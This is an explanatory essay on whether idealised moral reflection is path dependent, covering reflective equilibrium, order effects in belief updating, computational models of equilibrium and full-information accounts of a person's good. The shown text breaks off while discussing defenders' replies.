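# Path dependence in moral reflection: do different routes from the same start lead to the same values?

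## What does it mean for moral reflection to depend on its route?

Moral reflection is thinking in which people examine and revise their values. It is path dependent if the same person, starting from the same values, would end up with different values by taking a different route, such as encountering the same arguments, books, people and experiences in another order. The subject belongs to ethics and to metaethics, which studies what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true. It matters most to those who think a person's real values are the ones she would hold after thinking long and well, because their view works only if there is an answer to which values those are.

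Suppose a reader, Mara, wants to do good but has no worked-out view of how. She reads the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that if you ought to save a child drowning in front of you, you ought also to help strangers dying far away. Mara decides that distance doesn't excuse her from helping, gives to poverty relief, and comes to think of morality as helping people in trouble. Later she reads the philosopher Derek Parfit on whether it is better for more people to come into existence. She finds the puzzles clever but remote, because people who are never born are not in trouble.

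If she reads Parfit first instead, she spends a winter considering whether the happy lives of people who may never exist matter morally, and decides that they do. When she then reads Singer, she takes his drowning child example to show that distance in time matters as little as distance in space, and she ends up working to secure a long future for humanity. In both stories she has read and understood both authors.

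Mara's case is a variant of one in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last of Lukas Gloor's nine essays on moral anti-realism. Gloor imagines a person who can run experiments on simulated copies of her younger self. She could find out what she would value if she had read Parfit or Singer after the blog LessWrong instead of before it, or if she had first met effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) in San Francisco rather than Oxford. He says in a footnote that these were common ways into effective altruism, and adds that people's ethical views cluster by place and reflect what they read first. He gives no figures, and clustering would be weak evidence of path dependence because the people who settle in San Francisco may have differed from the people in Oxford before they read anything.

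### Routes, endpoints and procedures

Mara's reflection is far from finished after two books. She may reread Singer or argue with a friend, and the difference between the two stories may disappear within a month. So the interesting question is about idealised reflection, which is moral thinking with much more time, information and skill than people really have, and without error. A route is the sequence of arguments, facts, experiences and choices in a particular course of reflection. An endpoint is the set of values a person holds when reflection has stopped changing them.

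Idealised reflection requires an idealisation procedure, which specifies how to improve a person and how she is to reflect before anyone reads off her values. Gloor divides his version into an environment, the set of options open to the person, and a strategy, how she would use them. His preferred environment is a comfortable retreat with an AI advisor that knows the schools of philosophy and tries to stay neutral between values. She can talk with simulations of historical figures or try out life as someone born into another family. She decides what to ask and when to stop, and at the end she gives a precise statement of her values. Such a loose procedure allows an enormous number of routes. Gloor also describes a much tighter one, a fixed tree of yes-or-no questions that sorts people into types much as a personality quiz does. He suspects that many people, including himself, would refuse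 to have their values settled that way.

The American political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of what reflection aims at, which he called reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It is a state in which a person's judgements about cases and her general principles fit together after she has adjusted each to the other. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, describes the method as a series of steps. A person begins with her moral judgements and sets aside those she made in ignorance of the facts, in fear or anger, with something to gain, or with little confidence. Rawls called the rest considered judgements. She then proposes principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one or the other, repeating this until no conflict remains.

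Suppose she believes that the right act is always the one with the best total consequences, and also that a sheriff must not hang an innocent man to calm a mob. If hanging him really would have the best consequences, she has to give up one of these beliefs. Rawls said only that we have a choice. The handout lists three ways to choose: arbitrarily, by what seems more plausible, or by what in fact is more plausible. If she goes by what seems more plausible, and that varies with what she has recently read, her route can affect which belief she keeps. The handout also notes that the method does not assume that anyone ever reaches a final equilibrium, or that there is only one.

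An equilibrium counts as an endpoint only if no further reflection would disturb it. The legal scholar Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls’ Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, stresses that Rawls meant a state of affairs, not a technique, and thought new cases and further scrutiny could upset it. Mara may reach equilibrium after reading Singer and lose it when she reads Parfit.

Rawls also distinguished narrow from wide equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person considers only principles that more or less match what she already thinks, and smooths out small irregularities. In the wide version, she considers every conception she might plausibly come to accept, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments, and her sense of justice may undergo a "radical shift". Rawls thought the wide version was the one that mattered for moral philosophy, though he doubted anyone could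 fully reach it. On Mikhail's reading, Rawls allowed that a convinced utilitarian (someone who judges acts by the total well-being they produce) might change her mind because she read a book like *A Theory of Justice*.

### Three questions about where reflection ends

Mara's reflection is path dependent if changing only her route would change her endpoint. It is starting-point dependent if she and somebody who began with different values would reach different endpoints even if they reflected in the same way. It depends on the idealisation procedure if a different procedure, such as a search for narrow instead of wide equilibrium, would change her endpoint.

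A person who starts with values *s* and follows procedure *p* along route *r* reaches the endpoint *E*(*s*, *p*, *r*). Reflection is path dependent if *E* varies with *r* while *s* and *p* stay fixed. It depends on the starting point if *E* varies with *s*, and on the procedure if *E* varies with *p*, in each case with everything else fixed as far as possible.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two. Suppose Mara has a friend, Ben, who starts with different values, and each of them can read the two authors in either order, alone or in a seminar.

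- Suppose that every reader ends up with the priorities of whichever author came first, whoever the reader is and whether or not there is company. Then the route matters, while starting values and procedure do not.
- Suppose instead that Mara always ends with Singer's priorities and Ben always with Parfit's. Only the starting values matter.
- Or suppose that everyone who reads alone ends with Singer's priorities and everyone in the seminar ends with Parfit's, in either order. Now everything turns on the procedure.

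Real cases will mix all of these, so the source of an ordinary disagreement is hard to identify. Two philosophers who have argued for forty years began with different values and also encountered different books, teachers and events. If readers keep the priorities of the first author they read, Mara and Ben will disagree for life whenever they start with different books, and an onlooker could easily attribute this to a deep difference in their values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests a way to look for the source. When two people's equilibria differ, each should ask whether they started from different considered judgements, later adjusted them differently, or had different principles in view. At each point they ask who made the better decision, and whether they would now revise their own.

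The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats disagreement between people's equilibria as an objection about relativism, and the lack of a unique equilibrium for one person as a separate objection about indeterminacy. It distinguishes two kinds of indeterminacy. A person may drift from one equilibrium to another over time, or several may be open to her at once because her judgements and principles can fit together in more than one way. Rawls had already granted that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that her first judgements or the "course of reflection itself" may affect the principles she settles on, but he set the matter aside. In a later passage, which Mikhail quotes, he described the search carried to its limit and spoke of the conception "or plurality of conceptions" that would survive it.

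Whether a difference counts as one of route or of procedure depends on how much detail the procedure specifies. If the procedure requires Mara to read Singer before Parfit, her endpoint can no longer vary with the order of the two books. But someone chose that procedure over one that puts Parfit first, so the same worry applies to that choice. Gloor often speaks of different "runs" of reflection, which sometimes differ in their set-up and sometimes in how a person carries it out. Grouping these differences together is harmless for many purposes, but it matters for evidence, because an experiment that varies the order of arguments provides little evidence about the effect of changing a person's advisor or the company they keep.

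### Why the question is sharper for an anti-realist

Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone values or would value. If it is true, there may be an answer to whether possible future people count as much as present ones, and that answer would stay the same even if everyone came to believe the opposite.

Moral anti-realists deny that there are such truths. They can still believe that some things matter and that people can be wrong about what to value. Gloor, an anti-realist, thinks he has made progress in his own moral thinking and expects to make more.

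One way an anti-realist can make sense of that is idealising subjectivism, the view that what an idealised version of you would value determines what is valuable for you. On this view, Mara can want something badly and be mistaken, because she would stop wanting it if she knew more or thought better. A realist may also defer to Mara's idealised self, but because someone wise and well informed is more likely to notice what is valuable. The idealising subjectivist thinks that a thing is valuable for Mara because her idealised self would value it, and that there is nothing further to notice.

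Suppose that one route of idealised reflection leads Mara to prioritise relieving present poverty, and the other leads her to prioritise the long-run future. The realist can say that at least one of these endpoints is mistaken if they cannot both be right. But the realist then has a problem of knowledge, because she may not know which one is mistaken, and the split should lower her trust in reflection as a guide. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that objective moral facts are compatible with reflective equilibria that shift over time, and that a belief can become better justified by fitting better with the rest of what a person thinks.

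The idealising subjectivist cannot call either endpoint mistaken in this way, because she uses the endpoint to define what a mistake is. Each endpoint is mistaken by the standard of the other. On this view, before Mara opens either book, there is no single answer to what is valuable for her where the endpoints differ. How serious this problem is depends on what one wanted from the view. Joe Carlsmith, whom Gloor quotes at length, doubts that it can provide an authoritative standard, especially without strong empirical assumptions.

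### The convergence hypothesis

One such assumption is the convergence hypothesis: obvious mistakes aside, careful reflection ends in roughly the same values whatever the route. If it is true, an idealising subjectivist can speak of what Mara would value on reflection without saying which books she reads first. The hypothesis is about what minds would do, so it can't be established by defining value or reflection. Gloor also treats a related claim as empirical. He holds that naturalist moral realism, on which moral facts are part of the ordinary world, predicts that philosophically sophisticated reasoners would come to agree after ideal reflection, so people who believe it can be empirically wrong. His claim is bolder in one respect, because it requires different people to agree with each other. The convergence hypothesis could be true even if all of Mara's routes led to one set of values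 and all of Ben's led to another.

"Obvious mistakes" has to be defined without reference to where a route ends. Otherwise a defender could dismiss any route that led to different values as mistaken, and nothing could refute the hypothesis. The mistakes have to be listed in advance: false beliefs about the facts, errors of logic, arguments the person never met or has forgotten, exhaustion, and threats. "Roughly" needs a limit too. A sensible one is that the remaining differences would not change what the person does on any question important to her.

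A test of the hypothesis would compare many runs that start from the same Mara, follow the same procedure and differ only in route. The hypothesis would be confirmed if the runs ended with values that differed only in small ways, even on routes chosen to try to drive them apart. It would be refuted if two runs free of the listed mistakes covered the same material, ended with importantly different values, and kept them after each had studied the other's reasoning in full. The case is weak without that last condition, because if one Mara gives way when she hears from the other, she had not finished reflecting. The hypothesis would fail in another way if a run never settled, since there would be no endpoint to compare. The result could also be mixed, with runs converging on the wrongness of cruelty, for example, but not on the value of possible people.

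Nobody can return Mara to her starting values to test a different order. The nearest substitute is to randomly assign different orders to large groups of people, so that the groups start with about the same mix of values. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the order changed where at least some members stood when the study stopped, though that may be far short of an endpoint. Equal results don't show that the order had no effect on individuals. Suppose half of all readers keep the view they met first and the other half keep the view they met last. Then half of each group ends with Singer and half with Parfit, so the groups look identical even though the order decided every reader's outcome.

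## How can the order of considerations change where reflection ends?

Some ways of changing one's mind give the same result in any order. Suppose Mara wants to know whether a charity's programme saves lives, and starts with even odds that it does. One report is four times as probable if the programme works as if it doesn't, and another is only a quarter as probable. If Mara follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, she multiplies her odds by each of these ratios. She ends at even odds whichever report she reads first, though her odds after one report are 4 to 1 if she starts with the favourable one and 1 to 4 if she starts with the other.

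The two reports need not be independent. If one largely repeats the other, whichever she reads second should move her less, because she could have guessed most of it. The size of each step then depends on the order, but the steps still multiply to the likelihood ratio of both reports together, which is the same in either order.

This follows from several assumptions. Mara becomes certain of what each report says, and she forgets nothing. Before she reads anything, she has one probability for whatever the reports might say if the programme works and another if it doesn't, and reading doesn't change these conditional probabilities. She reads both reports whichever route she takes.

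Moral reflection fits most of these assumptions poorly. Singer's argument about the drowning child contains few new facts, and an ideal Bayesian, who already believes everything that follows from her beliefs, would not need to hear it. Parfit may raise a possibility that Mara had never thought of and so had assigned no probability. And because the rule is about beliefs, it covers values only if coming to value something consists in coming to believe something.

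Even for beliefs, the guarantee can fail once certainty goes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for experiences that make a claim seem more or less probable without settling it. If an experience moves the probability of a claim *E* to *q*, the new probability of any hypothesis *H* is

P_new(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × *q* + P(*H* | not *E*) × (1 − *q*),

where P(*H* | *E*) is the old probability of *H* given *E*. Let *E* be the claim that possible people matter morally. Suppose that a talk with a friend leaves Mara 80 per cent confident of it, and that an evening alone leaves her 30 per cent confident. She ends at 30 per cent if the evening comes last and at 80 per cent if the talk does, though she has followed the rule exactly both times.

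One can reply that the experiences differed between the two routes. The talk was much stronger evidence when it came second, because moving Mara from 30 to 80 per cent multiplies the odds by more than 9, while moving her from 50 to 80 per cent multiplies them by 4. If the talk always multiplies the odds by 4 and the evening always multiplies them by 3/7, Mara ends at about 63 per cent in either order. So whether order matters depends on whether a consideration has the same strength whatever the person already thinks.

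### A toy model of entrenchment

Entrenchment is the tendency of a view, once adopted, to weaken later considerations against it. The following model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

Let *x* stand for Mara's priorities. At 1 she cares only about people in trouble now, and at −1 only about the long-run future. She starts at 0. Singer's argument (A) adds 0.6 to *x* and Parfit's (B) subtracts 0.6, but *x* can't go above 1 or below −1. Once *x* is 0.5 or more from zero, arguments against the side she is on have half their usual effect.

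If Mara hears A first, she moves to 0.6. B now counts half, so it takes her back only to 0.3. If she hears B first, she moves to −0.6, and A brings her back to −0.3. She has heard the same two arguments, each of the same strength to a fresh listener, and she ends on opposite sides. Hearing both again in the same order makes things worse:

| Round | A first: after A | A first: after B | B first: after B | B first: after A |
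|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

From the third round on, *x* alternates between 1.0 and 0.7 on one route and between −1.0 and −0.7 on the other. By then Mara could recite both arguments on either route, so full information alone does not remove the dependence on order. Reversing the order the second time does not remove it either. A, B, B, A leaves her at 0.3 and B, A, A, B leaves her at −0.3, the same positions she reached after one round.

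The halving is plainly a mistake if Mara discounts B out of pride, and the convergence hypothesis sets such mistakes aside. But a person who holds a well-supported view has some reason to suspect that an argument against it contains a flaw she hasn't found yet. Mara applies this suspicion in only one direction. She discounts B because of A and never goes back to discount A because of B. If she could suspend judgement until she had heard both arguments, they would cancel and she would stay at 0. This is easy with two arguments, but with thousands of them over many years, she would have to hold no moral view at all until she had heard the last one.

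### When all routes must meet

The toy model illustrates a more general question that mathematicians have studied for many kinds of process. We can model reflection as a set of states, with permitted steps from some states to others. A fork is a state with more than one possible next step. The process terminates if no sequence of steps can go on for ever. It is confluent if any two routes out of the same state can be continued until they reach a common state. A process with both properties has exactly one endpoint for each starting state, whatever the person chooses at the forks.

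If reflection always terminates, Newman's lemma gives a way to show that all routes from the same start reach the same endpoint without comparing every pair of routes. It is enough to check that whenever two different next steps are possible, further steps can bring the resulting states to a common state. The proof works backwards from the endpoints. Take a state whose possible next states each have a unique endpoint. Any two of those next states can reach a common state, so both must share that state's endpoint. The original state therefore has a unique endpoint too.

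The lemma fails without termination. Suppose Mara wavers between Singer's and Parfit's views. Whenever she leans towards one, she may settle on it for good or start leaning towards the other. The two branches of any single fork can still lead to the same view, because if she switches, she can switch back and settle on the first view. But she may end up settled on either view, or waver for ever.

The toy model shows how the two conditions can conflict. If Mara may hear each argument only once, her reflection ends at either 0.3 or −0.3, and the two paths can't rejoin. If she may hear any argument as often as she likes, paths that split can always rejoin, because enough repetitions of A will bring her to 1.0 from anywhere on the scale. But then no view is final, because hearing B once more would move her again.

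A defender of convergence in moral reflection has to show that a person can't keep returning to the same values or finding new reasons to change them forever. The defender also has to show that, whichever step the person takes next, she could still reach the values that the alternative would have led her to. Steps that she can't undo are the obvious threat to this second claim.

### Other ways a route can make a difference

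Halving the opposition is a crude example of a step that changes the person who judges the next one. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor suggests a subtler example, in which a person's attachment to her principles might grow each time she reaches reflective equilibrium on what she knows so far. On that model, pauses between considerations matter as well as their order. If Mara puts her views in order after reading Singer and opens Parfit a year later, she has a worked-out position to defend, which she would not have if she read both in one week. Experiments on order effects could test whether people really become attached in this way.

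The route can also matter without any bias, because early choices affect what a person encounters later. If Mara reads Singer first, she gives to poverty relief, gets to know people who work in it, and reads what they recommend. If she reads Parfit first, she joins a group that discusses population ethics. Even if she weighs everything perfectly for ten years, the Bayesian guarantee may not apply, because she encounters different considerations on each route. Idealised reflection gives her much more time to read what she missed, which removes the difference if the list of relevant arguments is finite and she works through all of it. If there is always another argument to find, she has to choose which ones to read, and her choices will reflect the interests she developed along her route.

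Some experiences change what a person can appreciate. A year spent nursing a dying parent may alter what Mara notices in an argument about suffering, and no summary of that year would have the same effect. If both routes eventually include the year, the difference between them may disappear. But she can't undo the experience, and it may affect her differently if it comes after she has settled on a theory of what makes a life worth living. Gloor raises a further difficulty about deliberate changes to one's own mind, which is that a person considering one has to ask whether she would still trust the judgement of the person she would become.

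### Reflective equilibrium on a computer

Philosophers argued for decades about whether reflective equilibrium leads to one endpoint or many, but they had only loose descriptions of the method. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the method into a procedure that a computer can carry out. Their model contains a finite set of sentences on some topic, the denials of those sentences, and a fixed list of valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles.

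Three aims guide her. Account is the fit between her commitments and what her theory implies. Systematicity rewards a theory for implying much from few principles. Faithfulness is closeness to the commitments she began with. Each is a number with a maximum of 1, and the overall score of a state is their weighted sum:

*Z* = *α*_A × account + *α*_S × systematicity + *α*_F × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1. She begins with her initial commitments and picks the theory that scores best with them. Then she keeps the theory and picks the commitments that score best with it, and so on in alternation until neither step changes anything. If several options tie for best and her current one is not among them, she chooses at random. The model counts the result as a full equilibrium if no other state scores higher and the theory implies all of her commitments and nothing else.

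Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small moral example. A person believes that a judge must not frame an innocent woman to save five hostages from rioters, and that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five but must not push a fat man off a bridge to stop it. Under a candidate principle, one must let five people die if saving them requires killing another. This principle implies the judgements about the judge and the fat man but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the person ends the process by accepting the principle and giving up the belief that the bystander may divert the trolley.

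Under the formulas, that state scores 0.994, while keeping all three judgements as separate principles scores 0.913 because it is less systematic. If the weights are instead 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, so that faithfulness counts for much more and systematicity for less, keeping the three judgements scores slightly higher. This report treats the weights as part of the procedure, so this difference in outcome depends on the procedure, not the route.

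Path dependence arises when two principles fit a person's starting commitments equally well. Beisbart and colleagues describe a topic with seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and contradicts 4. A person who starts out accepting sentences 3 to 7 could organise most of them under either sentence 1 or sentence 2, but those two are incompatible, and nothing in her starting commitments favours one over the other. A random choice at the first step therefore decides which principle she ends up with, and both outcomes are full equilibria with the same score. If she had started by denying sentence 6 instead of accepting it, there would be no tie and she would always end with sentence 1.

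A tie of this kind differs from getting stuck. The process examines only some of the possible states, so it can stop at one that is not the best. This was fairly rare in Beisbart and colleagues' tests. Of 500 runs with random starting commitments, 95 per cent stopped at a state with the highest possible score, as did 88 per cent of another 500 with random weights. A person who is stuck could do better by searching harder, but this would not help someone at one of two equally good equilibria, because by her own standards she has nothing left to improve.

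### How often the endpoint is unique

Freivogel measured how common such splits are. He generated 13,000 random topics of seven sentences each, with five to eight arguments, and gave each topic two random sets of starting commitments. He then followed every branch created by a tie. Of the 26,000 set-ups, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium. In 10,440 of these, or 77 per cent, only one full equilibrium could be reached. In the other 23 per cent, the same starting commitments, arguments and weights could lead to different full equilibria.

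He also compared the two starting points within each topic. In 2,444 pairs, both led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these, or 27 per cent, it was the same one. So in this model it matters much more where a person starts than which way the ties fall. He repeated the exercise with other weights:

| Weights for account, systematicity, faithfulness | Same start leads to one full equilibrium | Two different starts lead to the same one |
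|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% |

The weights hardly affect how often a single starting point leads to a single outcome, but they affect whether different people agree. Freivogel attributes this agreement to systematicity, because few theories are both simple and far-reaching, so people who insist on such theories have fewer to choose from.

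Even when people don't reach full agreement, reflection in the model brings them somewhat closer. Only 7 per cent of the paired starting positions were compatible, meaning they could be combined without contradiction, compared with 31 per cent of the paired outcomes. But about one in six of the pairs that started out compatible became incompatible, because the only theories that could cover both people's commitments were so unwieldy that each person preferred a neater one of their own.

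In a separate set of 30 topics, Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting positions for each topic. Typically, about 870 of them reached full equilibrium, and together they reached only 22 different equilibria. That is far from "anything goes", although every sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium, and so did its denial. The outcomes from a single start together covered every sentence and every denial in only 8 of 30,879 cases.

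These numbers are weaker evidence about Mara than they seem, because in this model she has all the arguments from the start, and at each step she surveys every possible theory or every possible set of commitments. Freivogel notes that ties are the model's only source of path dependence. The model also always measures faithfulness against her initial commitments, not the ones she has adopted since, so every route stays tied to the same starting point and recent views don't become entrenched. Modelling Gloor's suggestion would require measuring faithfulness from her latest equilibrium, with a growing weight. Even with these limits, 23 per cent of the set-ups had more than one full equilibrium.

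The figure might be higher or lower for real topics. Freivogel expects more ties where there are more sentences, and notes that one detailed application of the method to a precautionary principle has well over a hundred elements. He thinks the hopes of a unique outcome outside the model are "very dim". But the model's random sentences have no meaning, and real moral arguments may favour some conclusions in ways that random ones don't. The model also leaves out how strongly a person holds each commitment, which could break many ties. And it doesn't let a person compare her conclusions with those of someone else, or of another version of herself, and reconsider.

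Later tests have not settled how the model behaves on larger topics. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) compared the original model with three variants on topics of 12 to 18 sentences. Two of the variants change only one sentence at a time, which is closer to how people revise their views. According to the report's summary, the results depended heavily on the set-up, a rather low share of outcomes were full equilibria, and the findings give no solid basis for extrapolating to larger topics. The variants that change one sentence at a time also found the best state less often as topics grew, so a person who reflects piecemeal may get stuck more often on questions large enough to matter. This is hard to check directly. One reconstruction of a famous article on the trolley problem needs 25 sentences, so the original model would have to compare about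 850 billion sets of commitments at every revision.

### Meeting cases one at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model that comes closer to Mara's situation, because its simulated people meet cases one by one. A case is a list of answers to yes-or-no questions. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of answers on which another case can differ from the central one and still be covered. Some cases come with an intuition to accept or reject them. When a principle conflicts with an intuition, the person can move the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. Entrenchment is strict in this model, because once a person has sorted a case, she never reopens it and may not adopt any principle that would sort it differently.

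A small example shows how a split begins. Suppose rescue cases differ only in whether the victim is near, whether helping is easy, whether it is sure to work, and whether nobody else could do it. In Mara's central case, the victim is near, helping is easy and sure to work, and others could help too. She thinks she must help in this case and in any case that differs from it in at most one way. Then she meets a distant victim whom only she can help, easily and surely. This case differs from the central one in two ways, but she feels that she must help. She can revise her principle to include it by changing the central case to a distant victim whom others could help, or to a near one whom only she can help. Both changes are equally small. Next she meets a near victim whom only she can help, easily but without being sure of success, and she has no intuition about what to do. Under the second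 principle she must help, but under the first she need not. Whichever answer she gives is permanent and limits every later change she can make.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated ten people reflecting separately on cases with five features, and counted how many different equilibria they reached. The number was close to ten on average when the people started with different principles. It was lower when they started with the same principle, but it rose with the share of cases that came with intuitions, because each clash between an intuition and a principle requires another choice. The number stayed low only when the ten people shared a great deal, including their starting principle, their habits for dealing with conflicts, their ranking of the features by importance, and the order of the cases.

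People who share a principle, their intuitions and the order in which they meet the cases can still end in different places, because small random differences in how they handle conflicts add up. This is the most telling result for path dependence, because these people are in effect repeated runs of one person. Different orders made them diverge more. But when Baumgaertner and Lassiter looked at how far people's final principles overlapped, a shared starting principle increased the overlap more than a shared order did.

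Nobody in the model may reconsider a verdict, so it is unsurprising that the results depend on early verdicts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose that rule to make equilibrium easier to reach, and they argue that a more realistic process would make it even harder to bring people together. That is doubtful for differences caused by the order in which people consider cases, because a person who could reopen her early cases might correct them. The simulated people also don't talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that conversation would bring them together much faster.

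### Whether reflection settles at all

All these models guarantee that a person's reflection stops. The philosopher Daniel Bonevac argued in *Reflection without Equilibrium* (2004) that it may never stop, drawing on belief revision theory, the formal study of how to restore consistency among one's beliefs. According to Freivogel, Bonevac is also one of two critics who hold that the result depends on the order of operations, or on which of several permissible adjustments a person makes. Freivogel objects that such criticism relies on general theories of belief change rather than on a worked-out version of reflective equilibrium.

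Reflection could fail to settle if the case a person is considering always seems the most compelling. Suppose Mara thinks the right act is the one with the best consequences. The case of the sheriff and the mob persuades her that one must never harm the innocent, even to produce a better outcome overall. Then she imagines a million people dying because someone would not bruise one innocent man's arm, and she returns to her first view until she thinks of the sheriff again. She can keep switching between the two views forever without making a logical error or holding a false belief about the facts.

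Beisbart and his co-authors prove that reflection can't go in circles in their model. Each change of theory or commitments raises the overall score, so a person can't return to an earlier state, and a finite stock of sentences gives her only finitely many states to pass through. Mara, who does circle, lacks a single scale that stays the same from one case to the next. The proof also assumes that no new arguments are added. A new argument changes which sentences imply which, and therefore the scores, so the process has to start again. If new arguments never run out, each stage of a person's reflection may end while her reflection as a whole continues forever.

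Baumgaertner and Lassiter make reflection end in a different way. They forbid people to reopen a case, let no one consider a case more than twice, and remove the intuition about it the second time. In their account, people who may put off a conflict indefinitely risk never reaching equilibrium, but rules that force each person to an equilibrium make it harder for different people to reach the same one. Gloor similarly argues, without a model, that very open-minded reflection doesn't reliably end, and that a person who wants a result has to become more conservative as she nears the end. If he is right, some entrenchment is part of how reflection finishes, so not all of it is a mistake. The Beisbart model shows that a person can leave every commitment open to revision and still come to a stop, but she needs a finite list of considerations and fixed weights for her aims, and even then a tie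 may leave her with two possible stopping points.

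## Can "what you would value on reflection" be defined without choosing a route?

An idealising subjectivist might hope to avoid choosing a route by describing only the person who has finished reflecting. On this view, what is valuable for Mara is whatever she would value if she knew everything relevant. She would then have read Singer, Parfit and all the replies to both, so the order in which she read them might seem not to matter. From the late 1970s, several philosophers developed theories of this kind, mostly about what is good for a person rather than what is morally right. Critics replied that nobody could be fully informed in the way these theories require, and many of the problems they found arise because a person has to learn things in some order.

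### What full information was meant to achieve

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the approach to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill held that the better of two options for a person is the one she would prefer, leaving aside moral considerations, if she were fully acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick thought she would need "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having each would be like.

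Richard Brandt gave a modern version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He proposed that "good" should mean "rational to desire", and that a desire is rational if the person would still have it after what he called cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the patient repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the available information that could affect her desires. This information consists of what the science of her day accepts, facts that public evidence supports, and the principles of logic. Brandt called the process value-free because nobody tells her what is worth wanting. Suppose Mara wants to become a surgeon because she thinks it would make her father proud. If her desire fades when she dwells on the fact that he would hardly notice, it was not rational.

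Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), turned the informed person into an adviser. He proposed that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she considered her situation with full and vivid knowledge and no errors of reasoning. The change matters because the actual Mara, who is ill, may badly need a second medical opinion even though a fully informed Mara would have no use for one. Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) calls such theories Ideal Advisor accounts.

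Defenders wanted to leave room for mistakes. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) explains that if whatever a person approves of is right for her simply because she approves of it, she already judges as well as she can, and reflection is superfluous. Defenders also wanted a person's good to stay connected to that person. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why anyone should take an interest in her own good if it need have nothing to do with what motivates her. Robert Noggle similarly argues in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* that the ends by which we judge a life must not be completely alien to the person living it. It is hard to meet both aims because removing Mara's errors changes her, and the more she changes, the less obvious it is that the desires at the end are hers.

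### Knowing a life from the inside

Velleman objects to the instruction to represent the facts vividly, because the same fact can appear in a sentence, a photograph or a story, and each may move a person differently. A table of malaria deaths and a film of one mother at a bedside may be equally accurate about what a donation would prevent. Requiring accuracy and vividness doesn't determine which to use, because there are many vivid ways to show the same fact.

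Loeb's worries are more practical. According to *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the debate by the writer Gwern, Loeb argues that learning enough would take lifetimes and that a person's verdicts might keep changing as more information came in. Brandt could limit the information to the science of the day, but then what is good for Mara would depend on the date.

The most detailed attack is Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). Suppose Mara could become a nurse in a refugee camp or a scholar in a quiet college, and her fully informed self must judge which life would be better for her. Reading about ten years in the camp would not tell her what those years are like for the nurse, just as no summary could replace the year spent with a dying parent. So it seems she would have to live both lives to compare them.

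Suppose she lives the two lives in turn, first at the camp and then at the college, and remembers everything. The library may seem a relief to her, or shamefully idle, where a Mara who had never nursed would simply have found it interesting. She may also act differently, and then she is not living the scholar's life. If she does live it exactly as the scholar would, what she learned in the camp can't influence her while she is at the college, and it is unclear how she could judge the two lives together. Sobel recalls his own example of someone who samples all her possible first kisses in turn. That person can't experience the later ones as she would have if she had never kissed anyone.

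The order of the samples therefore matters, and the idea of full information doesn't specify one. Ten lives can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. If each life affects how Mara experiences the later ones, "Mara, having lived all ten" describes many possible people, who may disagree about which life was best.

Mara could instead forget each life before she begins the next. She would come to each one fresh, but in the college she would remember nothing of the camp, so she couldn't compare them. All her memories could return at the end, but the person who receives them has tastes and loyalties of her own, and she now remembers the library alongside the camp. Her verdict may also differ from one period to another, and then it is unclear which verdict counts. Gwern reports that Sobel also suggests she might go mad, or find her ordinary self so pathetic that she would wish that self dead. These suggestions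 are weaker because they rest on guesses about how a very unusual mind would react.

Sobel, as quoted in Murphy (1999), argues more generally that the limitations full information removes help to shape our capacity to value things as we do. A nurse's devotion to her patients, for instance, may depend on her not having lived ten other lives. Rosati likewise doubts that anyone could take a bird's-eye view of all her possible lives. Mara always takes in information as a person with particular traits, and the traits that let her appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another.

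### How defenders have replied

Gwern collects several replies from graduate theses. In one, Anton Tupa argues that a judge can assess a life without adopting the viewpoint of the person who lives it, because knowing what something is like is not the same as valuing it. If he is right, Mara could remember the college accurately without coming to love it as the scholar does, and the order of the samples would matter much less. This is plausible for the taste of mustard but less so for being a parent, because finding the child enormously important is a large part of what that experience is like.

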